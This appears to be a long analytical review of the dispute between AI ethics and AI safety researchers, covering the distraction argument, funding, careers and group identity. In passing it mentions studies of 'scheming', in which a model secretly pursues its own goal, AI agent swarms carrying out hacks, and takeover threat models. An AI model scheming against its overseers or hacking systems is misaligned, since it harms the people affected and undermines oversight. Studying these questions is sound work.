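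They also found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's contracts prevented staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to dwell on catastrophe would have little reason to silence employees who worried about it.

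Swoboda and colleagues point to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. The veto also weakens the premise that companies gain from the warnings, since in this case fear of catastrophe led to a bill that threatened to cost them money.

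Some executives have made the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Talk of extinction may still help a company that wants to look powerful to investors or responsible to ministers. But if companies can benefit from either message, the benefit to a company is poor evidence that an extinction warning is a diversion.

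Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator might have to choose which to prioritize.

The paper's conclusion about legislatures is too confident. Newsom's signatures and veto show what California decided, but not how much time legislators and campaigners spent on the vetoed bill that they could have spent on other bills. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper also relies partly on Grunewald's evidence for its claim that interest in present harms has persisted.

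### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on individual readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

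One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had taken real headlines and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

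Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how far AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

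The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the headlines' effects on those ratings. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could produce such a difference, after a correction for the large number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

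| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
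| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Defenders of the distraction argument would expect this fall, because someone who has just read about extinction may find a biased hiring system small by comparison.

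The fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment. But the third was not an exact repeat of the second, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in each category instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of the table and more cautious than their title.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. So the extinction headlines increased fear of existential harms, which had started lower, but did not raise it above fear of present harms.

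One weakness of these ratings as a test of the distraction argument is that participants can call every danger serious, while a donor with one grant cannot fund every applicant. Rankings would come closer to the donor's choice, because moving one item up pushes another down. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments but based their conclusion on the ratings. They also tested only one exposure to five headlines, while people who follow the news may see such headlines for months. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

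A much smaller survey gave a similar result. A participant in an AI safety course questioned 82 people, asking some about safety first and others about bias first. Those asked about safety first were more supportive of policy against AI bias (β = .23, a modest effect). They did not consider bias less significant or want less research funding for it. Starting with bias didn't reduce concern about safety either. People who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of .28, where 1 is a perfect match). However, 82 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of concern, and a single effect among several measures could be due to chance.

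### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

In late 2023, Grunewald looked for distraction outside the laboratory by examining what had happened to present harms since the spring, when the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement put extinction in the news. He published the results on a forum close to AI safety, where the 82-person survey also appeared, and describes himself as nearer to the safety camp. He called each piece of his evidence weak on its own.

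He used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about present harms and the people working on them, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those about "AI ethics" by 0.1. For most of the other subjects, he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

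These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false. For example, a new chatbot might prompt people to look up both extinction and Bender, and it would then look as if one interest had caused the other. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of AI companies, also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time. The extinction debate may have brought a larger audience to people who complained that it was drowning them out.

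Grants to organisations that work on present harms did not stop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. It also gave Gebru's institute a slightly larger grant than before, for a shorter period. But foundations can take many months to decide, so grants made in August may reflect opinions their staff formed before the spring.

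Grunewald's strongest example is President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although warnings of extinction had been in the news for half a year. Buolamwini had warned in October that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency since the summer.

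Grunewald counts the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 as some evidence that extinction warnings crowd out present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that an international meeting should deal with dangers that no country can handle alone, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable division of labour, provided those governments do address these problems.

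Interest in almost everything connected with AI rose in 2023, which limits all of this evidence. Present-harm concerns could have gained searches, followers and grants but still received less attention and money than they would have without the extinction warnings. Grunewald's findings make a collapse in support for present-harm work very unlikely, but they don't rule out the possibility that the warnings slowed its growth.

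### A newsroom's agenda and a legislature's calendar

Extinction warnings could distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. A person can become more worried about both bias and extinction, but an editor has only one lead story, and a committee cannot spend the same hours on catastrophic risks and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individual minds, but considers the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

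Newsrooms are the easiest of these institutions to study. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used a language model to extract the negative effects each article mentioned and sorted these into six categories. Effects on society came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental risks.

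*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, also found that coverage concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental risks. In the United States, left-leaning outlets emphasised those risks too, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users.

A subject that ranks fifth of six cannot have taken most of the space. But these counts give a front-page interview the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. A newspaper could mention job losses in hundreds of business stories and still focus on extinction in the interviews that politicians notice. The counts also omit many articles behind paywalls, and the articles they include predate the events of 2026, when warnings of extinction were far more prominent.

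Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a change in media coverage in autumn 2026. That summer, swarms of AI agents had carried out real hacks that made only a few headlines. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, the coverage was, by their estimate, orders of magnitude greater. They think warnings like Coxon's are sincere but mistaken, and that the media favour them over better-grounded concerns.

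Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap mostly by what makes news. Hacks happen every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is a visceral idea, and safety advocates were eager to talk to journalists once a resignation gave them the chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that many people say AI worries them when pollsters ask, but only about half a per cent of Americans name it, or technology more generally, as the country's most important problem. A story about AI therefore needs something unusual to reach people who don't already follow the subject.

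The comparison supports part of the distraction argument, since extinction warnings received a great deal of coverage in September 2026. It is weaker evidence that they drew this coverage away from the hacks, which had come to light before Coxon resigned and had already lost the media's interest. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that the two communities are competing, because safety advocates were among those most frustrated by how little notice the hacks received. Journalists seem to prefer a person with a frightening prediction to a technical incident without visible victims, and that would be a problem for reporting on biased software even if nobody mentioned extinction.

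Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a broader complaint that November. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he agreed that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but objected that a debate about whether AI will kill everyone leaves no room for anything else. He wanted policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. He also wanted more discussion of improvements to health care, and of schools, which he thinks AI is damaging even though it could give every pupil a tutor.

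Unlike most critics of extinction warnings, Mollick thinks AI's benefits get too little attention, as well as its harms. He was also surprised by how rarely journalists ask workers and managers about AI, compared with people in the technology industry. This is probably his most useful point, because an editor could act on it without deciding whether extinction is likely. "All the attention" is an exaggeration, though, because much of the earlier coverage dealt with effects on society.

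A burst of coverage may also have little lasting effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection to their own lives. If that is right, extinction can dominate the news for a week without drawing many volunteers or voters away from other causes.

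Neither Grunewald nor Swoboda and colleagues counted hearings, staff or drafting hours, so there is even less evidence about legislatures. A proper test would compare how much time committees spent on present harms before and after extinction became a prominent concern, preferably using legislatures where it did not as a control group.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a subtler effect that such a count would still miss. If officials assume that superhuman AI will arrive, they stop treating its arrival as something policy can promote or prevent, and they fit every other decision around it. Present harms might then stay on the agenda while the choice about whether to build the technology drops off it. This criticism fits governments and companies racing to build superintelligence, but not campaigners who want to ban it, since a ban makes sense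 only if people can still decide against building it.

### Whether worries about AI reinforce one another

Safety advocates usually reply that worries about AI reinforce one another. Learning that a technology is dangerous in one way seldom makes it seem safer in another, and a public that distrusts AI companies may support many kinds of regulation. Swoboda and colleagues argue that fear of future catastrophe strengthens the case for regulating companies now.

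Narayanan came to accept much of this reply. He had once believed the distraction argument, but when Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the claim that warnings distract individuals from the claim that they distract the coalitions that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither. He wrote that since Biden's order, the ethics and safety coalitions had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His later complaint about coverage of Coxon concerns the media, which fall outside both claims.

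European politics offers a possible example of the same thing. According to the 82-person survey's author, a group of members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with a letter of their own. They were sceptical of its warnings about extinction, but their letter may have sped up the EU's AI Act, which serves both camps by requiring companies to show that they have taken reasonable precautions.

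The reply is most convincing when one measure, such as independent testing before release, addresses both kinds of harm, and less convincing when the remedies conflict. Some safety analysts have wanted only a few developers to build the most advanced systems, because a race with fewer competitors is easier to slow down. Many ethics researchers think this would give more power to companies they already consider too powerful. Even if the two causes shared every policy aim, they would still compete for foundation money.

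Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint. Yudkowsky has objected that "modern small issues" derailed work on preventing AI from killing everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports only how extinction headlines affected concern about present harms, so it does not test his claim.

People who think the dispute is overblown often compare it to environmentalism, where campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or the loss of birds. Grunewald is less sure that the comparison helps. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and cutting it would bring quick, local benefits, yet climate change gets much of the attention. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades, and it might have fallen faster if campaigners had talked less about the climate. But rules that limit fossil fuel burning can reduce both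 problems.

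## How money, methods and careers keep the communities apart

A student who worries about biased software and about extinction will have trouble finding a career that covers both. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, ask readers to imagine a computer science student at an American university who cares about the ethical consequences of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about how to do the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. In her spare time she reads research posted on those forums about making the models safer. She never comes across AI ethics, though nobody tells her to avoid it.

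### Two routes from the same classroom

Some of the sorting probably happens before a student picks a course. Effective altruists use numbers to compare causes, and in AFP's *Effective Altruism* the philosopher Theodore Lechterman suggests, without giving figures, that this may appeal more to engineers and software developers than to humanities graduates.

A student interested in safety can follow an established route. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from about September 2026, directs beginners to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and to 80,000 Hours, a careers service with a job board. Students who want research training apply to programmes such as ARENA or MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS grew about twentyfold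 in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Donors close to effective altruism fund much of this training. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, reports that BlueDot has also begun to make grants, so the organisation that taught a newcomer may also fund her first project.

A sociologist who wants to work in AI safety also needs a reputation in the field. Many safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong, an online forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough by itself. Knowing people also helps with getting hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas taking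 on someone he knows is much easier. The likely employers are AI companies and non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models or study how to control them. METR has recruited former staff of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another safety funder. Hiring through personal connections saves time in a small field that is in a hurry, but it puts the sociologist at a disadvantage because nobody there has met her.

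A classmate with the same worry might take a seminar on algorithmic fairness and stay on for a doctorate. Her supervisor will probably want her to submit a paper to FAccT or AIES, both peer-reviewed conferences. Joy Buolamwini took a similar route. While at MIT she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which the Ford Foundation later supported, and then published *Gender Shades*. Other graduates go to universities or to research organisations such as the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. Company ethics teams used to be another option, but they have looked riskier since Google parted with Gebru and Mitchell.

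By now the two graduates read different things and know different people. Judging by the records Roytburg and Miller collected, few people in their position go on to write papers together. Even the word "safety" can put the second graduate off. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include an audit of hiring software. But safety researchers and organisations often describe their field more narrowly, so someone who audits hiring software could easily assume that a safety fellowship is for other people.

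### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple still provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Its biggest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

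The largest coalition for public-interest work is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among the members. The foundations chose five subjects: democracy, education, culture, work and security. They use "security" to cover matters such as driverless cars and automated loan decisions.

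Some donors fit neither side neatly. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds safety work. It also funds community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced grants to protect power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks and to reduce risks from biotechnology. Its president called progress and safety "natural complements, not competing approaches".

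| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | Committed in 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | $351 million | Committed in 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | The same | Over $1 billion | Expected in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | About $350 million | Expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI safety and related work | About $250 million | Expected in 2026 |
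| OpenAI Foundation | Community organisations | $50 million | First two rounds, from December 2025 |
| Humanity AI | Its five subjects | $500 million | Five years from autumn 2025 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Security of emerging technologies | $100 million | Five years from July 2026 |

Dividing Humanity AI's total by five gives $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. This ratio is very rough, partly because Coefficient counts promises, some of which cover several years, such as more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. The bulletin estimates Coefficient's safety giving in 2025 at $400 million by adding up public grants from two of the organisation's funds. Its figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are estimates for the whole of 2026, and its list counts some money twice because funders give to one another. None of these sums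 includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Humanity AI's total is even harder to interpret. Its members mostly make their own grants, and the announcement does not separate new money from grants they would have made anyway. The common fund is small. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for nine organisations, including AI Now and Gebru's institute, DAIR; $3 million for public discussions in libraries; and $10 million for an open call. When the call opened in September, Humanity AI (2026) limited it to community-led projects on education, work and culture, so a university laboratory wanting to audit a bank's lending software would struggle to qualify. On the other hand, the coalition's total leaves out university salaries, government research grants and foundations outside it, all of which can support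 work on present harms.

Private donors probably give much more to safety than to work on present harms. This is partly because safety work costs more. Coefficient pays for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies, while interviews with warehouse workers are cheaper. Much of the gap is recent. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million, not far above Humanity AI's later yearly average.

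The funding gap could soon become far larger. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders intend to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public-benefit fund. But the share price may fall, many employees cannot sell most of their stock until spring 2027, and the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare to AI. Groups that criticise AI companies would also have to decide whether to take the money.

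### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Fortune (2023) repeated the critics' main fear, that the network would turn Washington's attention to long-term risks. One critic quoted in a further Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". People with this funding worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had chosen to look into AI.

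Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight objected that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the conservative magazine The New American, went further and suggested that companies were stoking fear to get laws that suited them. That doesn't follow from the fellows' salaries, which a foundation paid.

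Horizon's supporters describe it as a way to bring expertise into government. Founders Pledge, which recommends the institute to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. A critic could use the same fact to argue that the funder's influence lasts. Effective altruists discussed Politico's investigation in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. The poster thought Politico had made the movement look like a conspiracy, but one commenter agreed that the strategy of keeping influence inside AI companies deserved discussion. The commenter cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and says many of the movement's institutions won't fund such campaigns for fear of losing that influence.

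A fellow's salary is evidence of access, but showing influence would take a bill that changed because of a fellow's advice. The best example of influence comes from elsewhere in the network. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation and had sat on Horizon's advisory board, said at a RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and an executive action due the following week. The executive action was almost certainly Biden's order on AI, which also dealt with present harms, so in that case the network's influence did not keep those harms off the agenda.

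In 2023 critics feared that effective altruist donors would spare companies from rules. By 2026 the main accusation was that these donors were pushing for tougher regulation. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), David Sacks complains of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that does this.

### What each side accepts as evidence

Safety researchers want to prevent failures in systems that nobody has built yet. They reason about what a very capable agent would do, forecast when one might exist and test current models for early signs of trouble. In a capability test, they might ask a model to break into a computer and record how often it succeeds. They learn little about next year's model if it fails, and even if it succeeds, they don't know what it would do outside the test.

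Ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use. An auditor can compare error rates for different groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, and a fieldworker can interview people whose benefits a program cut off. Researchers also use social theory to explain why the same groups keep losing out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, contrast this long-standing concern about injustice and tangible harm with the anticipatory approach of safety research. The contrast affected how they collected papers. For ethics they could take everything from FAccT and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which authors post before formal review.

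Safety researchers have practical reasons to avoid conventional academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write academic papers, or were too busy.

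Safety researchers' informality has drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. Those critics took the danger seriously and wanted more careful experiments. Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced technology, thinks safety researchers start by assuming, without argument, that any capable system will resemble an animal, though no AI has gone through the evolutionary struggle that made animals want to survive. Transformer, which gathered many of these complaints, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so the field does pay for some criticism of itself.

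A great deal of AI safety research goes through the same peer review as other machine-learning research, and machine-learning researchers of every kind post preprints. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort papers from twelve peer-reviewed conferences held from 2020 to 2025, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics. Because they relied on keywords, the safety total may include work on ordinary reliability by people who have no interest in extinction risk.

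Engineers complain in return that ethics research demands "justice" without telling a programmer what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair for some social theory but weak against audits, since companies narrowed the gaps that *Gender Shades* had measured. A more serious problem with audits is that nobody can audit a system before it exists. Waiting for documented harm would be reckless if the first failure of a superintelligence might leave no chance to recover, but if superintelligence is impossible, reasoning about it will not help the person whom a biased system rejected. So researchers who disagree about the danger also disagree about which methods deserve respect, and work that one side considers better may not impress the other.

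### One safety culture or several

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They base this on an analysis of its web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers and its prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. Forum readers learn which problems matter, forecasts make those problems seem urgent, and careers advisers steer people into jobs where they can work on them. In a prize competition, a donor can choose the question and decide which answers are convincing. Members take the group's assumptions with them when they move into companies, universities and policy organisations.

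This is a good account of how the safety community recruits members and sustains itself. It cannot show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth. Ethics researchers also have conferences, sympathetic foundations and moral commitments, and a comparison might have shown much the same habits among them.

Interviews also cast doubt on how united the safety community is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more of the experts opposed parts of it than the interviewer had expected. The sample is small, and members of a community can share methods while disagreeing about conclusions. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against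 assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. It is therefore safer to say that safety researchers share a way of working than that they share a moral outlook.

Ahmed is critical of the community the study describes. In a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she says it keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, think the power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say. The study's details about forums and training still match what insiders told Transformer.

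### Whether separate money causes the division

Donors did not create the original disagreement. Crawford attacked fears of superintelligence in 2016, long before Coefficient was committing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the subject. She was, however, already complaining about the millions those fears had attracted. Beliefs also explain much of where the money goes. American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so people who thought it urgent turned to donors who agreed with them.

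The collapse of FTX is a weak test of whether separate funding alone kept the communities apart. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums to safety and longtermist projects through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that November. If funding alone explained the division, losing so much of it should have pushed some safety researchers towards other funders and colleagues. Ahmed and her colleagues found the safety community still strong, and the quarrel over the pause letter followed within months. But Open Philanthropy still funded safety work, so researchers had less need to look elsewhere.

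Sharing a funder does not seem to bring people together either. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, but a different team runs its safety grants, so a local charity and an alignment researcher can both receive its money without ever meeting. Coefficient has also moved towards present concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The subject would suit many ethics researchers, but the call is part of Coefficient's global health work, and its budget is tiny compared with the one for safety.

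Some people and institutions do have ties to more than one sector. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide, holds posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016 as a forum for industry, academics and campaigners, now has one of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants. Organisations funded by both camps' main donors are harder to find. None of the nine organisations that received $500,000 from Humanity AI is among the grantees named in Coefficient's September post, though the post names only a few of the hundreds that Coefficient supports.

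Money probably does more to preserve the division than it did to start it. Each community can now train its own students, pay them and give them an audience, so neither needs the other's approval to survive. A funder could test how much this matters by offering grants only to teams with members from both fields, choosing at random among the good applications, and checking some years later whether members of the funded teams still worked together more than members of the others did.

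## How a view about risk becomes a mark of identity

Separate donors and conferences explain why members of the two communities seldom meet, but people can work apart without despising one another. Three theories from social science describe how a disagreement about facts can become a quarrel between groups. All three were developed to explain other subjects, and researchers have tested only one of them on opinions about AI, and only in part.

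### Three theories of group conflict

Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out social identity theory in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979). The theory built on experiments in which Tajfel told Bristol schoolboys that he had grouped them by something trivial, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. Each boy divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. The boys favoured their own group, and often accepted less money for it if that left the other group further behind. Tajfel and Turner inferred that people get some of their self-respect from their groups, and therefore want those groups to compare well with others, especially similar ones. Members of a group that compares badly can compete harder, pick another standard of comparison, or take pride in whatever outsiders look down on.

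Applied to AI, the theory would explain why two groups that both distrust technology companies are so harsh on each other. Both offer to protect the public from AI, which makes them rivals. A community with less money can stress how well it knows the people AI harms, while its rival can stress how many lives are at stake. The theory was developed outside this dispute, and a test of it here would have to measure how strongly researchers identify with their community and whether that predicts hostility better than their beliefs about AI do.

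Scientists do what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls boundary work when they describe science in a way that shuts out a rival. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he used the Victorian physicist John Tyndall as an example. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on experiment when he argued against the clergy. Engineers were useful too, so he set scientists apart from them by stressing that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake.

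People do something similar when they argue over who counts as an AI expert. In an autumn 2026 essay in Prospect, Emily Bender complains that reporters believe anyone inside the industry, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and put its critics in a "sceptics box". She also draws boundaries of her own, pointing out that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off that season's alarm, was a 27-year-old junior researcher, and that very few cognitive scientists share Geoffrey Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers, too, disregard their expertise and dismiss present harms as politically one-sided "pet issues". Gieryn's theory is also borrowed here. Quotations like these are evidence that people draw boundaries, but they don't show that this changed anyone's mind about AI.

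Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence about a danger partly by how accepting it would affect one's standing in a group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues developed the idea in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). One person's opinion about global warming has no measurable effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. In a later survey of 1,500 American adults by Kahan and two others, described in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, people's cultural values correlated strongly with what they believed most scientists thought about climate change, nuclear waste and handguns. Skill with numbers may not prevent identity-protective cognition, because in a 2012 study by Kahan and others the most numerate Americans were also the most divided over climate change. Critics object that these researchers never define culture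 clearly and confuse it with values, worldviews and political ideology.

The same incentives could plausibly affect AI researchers. A safety researcher who decides that extinction is very unlikely may lose their career and much of their social life. An ethics researcher who decides that language models are highly capable may sound to colleagues as if they are promoting AI companies.

Researchers have tested part of Kahan's theory on AI. Surveys have linked cultural values such as individualism to Americans' attitudes towards the technology. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) builds on Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's claim, which Kahan also drew on, that people's worries about different hazards go together because they come from the same worldview. The study uses a national Pew survey to group Americans by how they see AI's risks and benefits, and compares the groups' concern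 about speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers. But worries can also go together because some people are more anxious than others. To test identity protection itself, researchers would need to show people the same evidence about AI and vary only whether their own side or the other side appeared to endorse it.

A small survey at Harvard found that experts were harder to persuade than newcomers, as the theory would predict. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. No self-described expert raised it, and 20 per cent lowered it. The experts may have been defending a position, or they may have heard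 the arguments before. The 89 people who completed both surveys had chosen to attend, and their median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, so they were hardly typical of the public.

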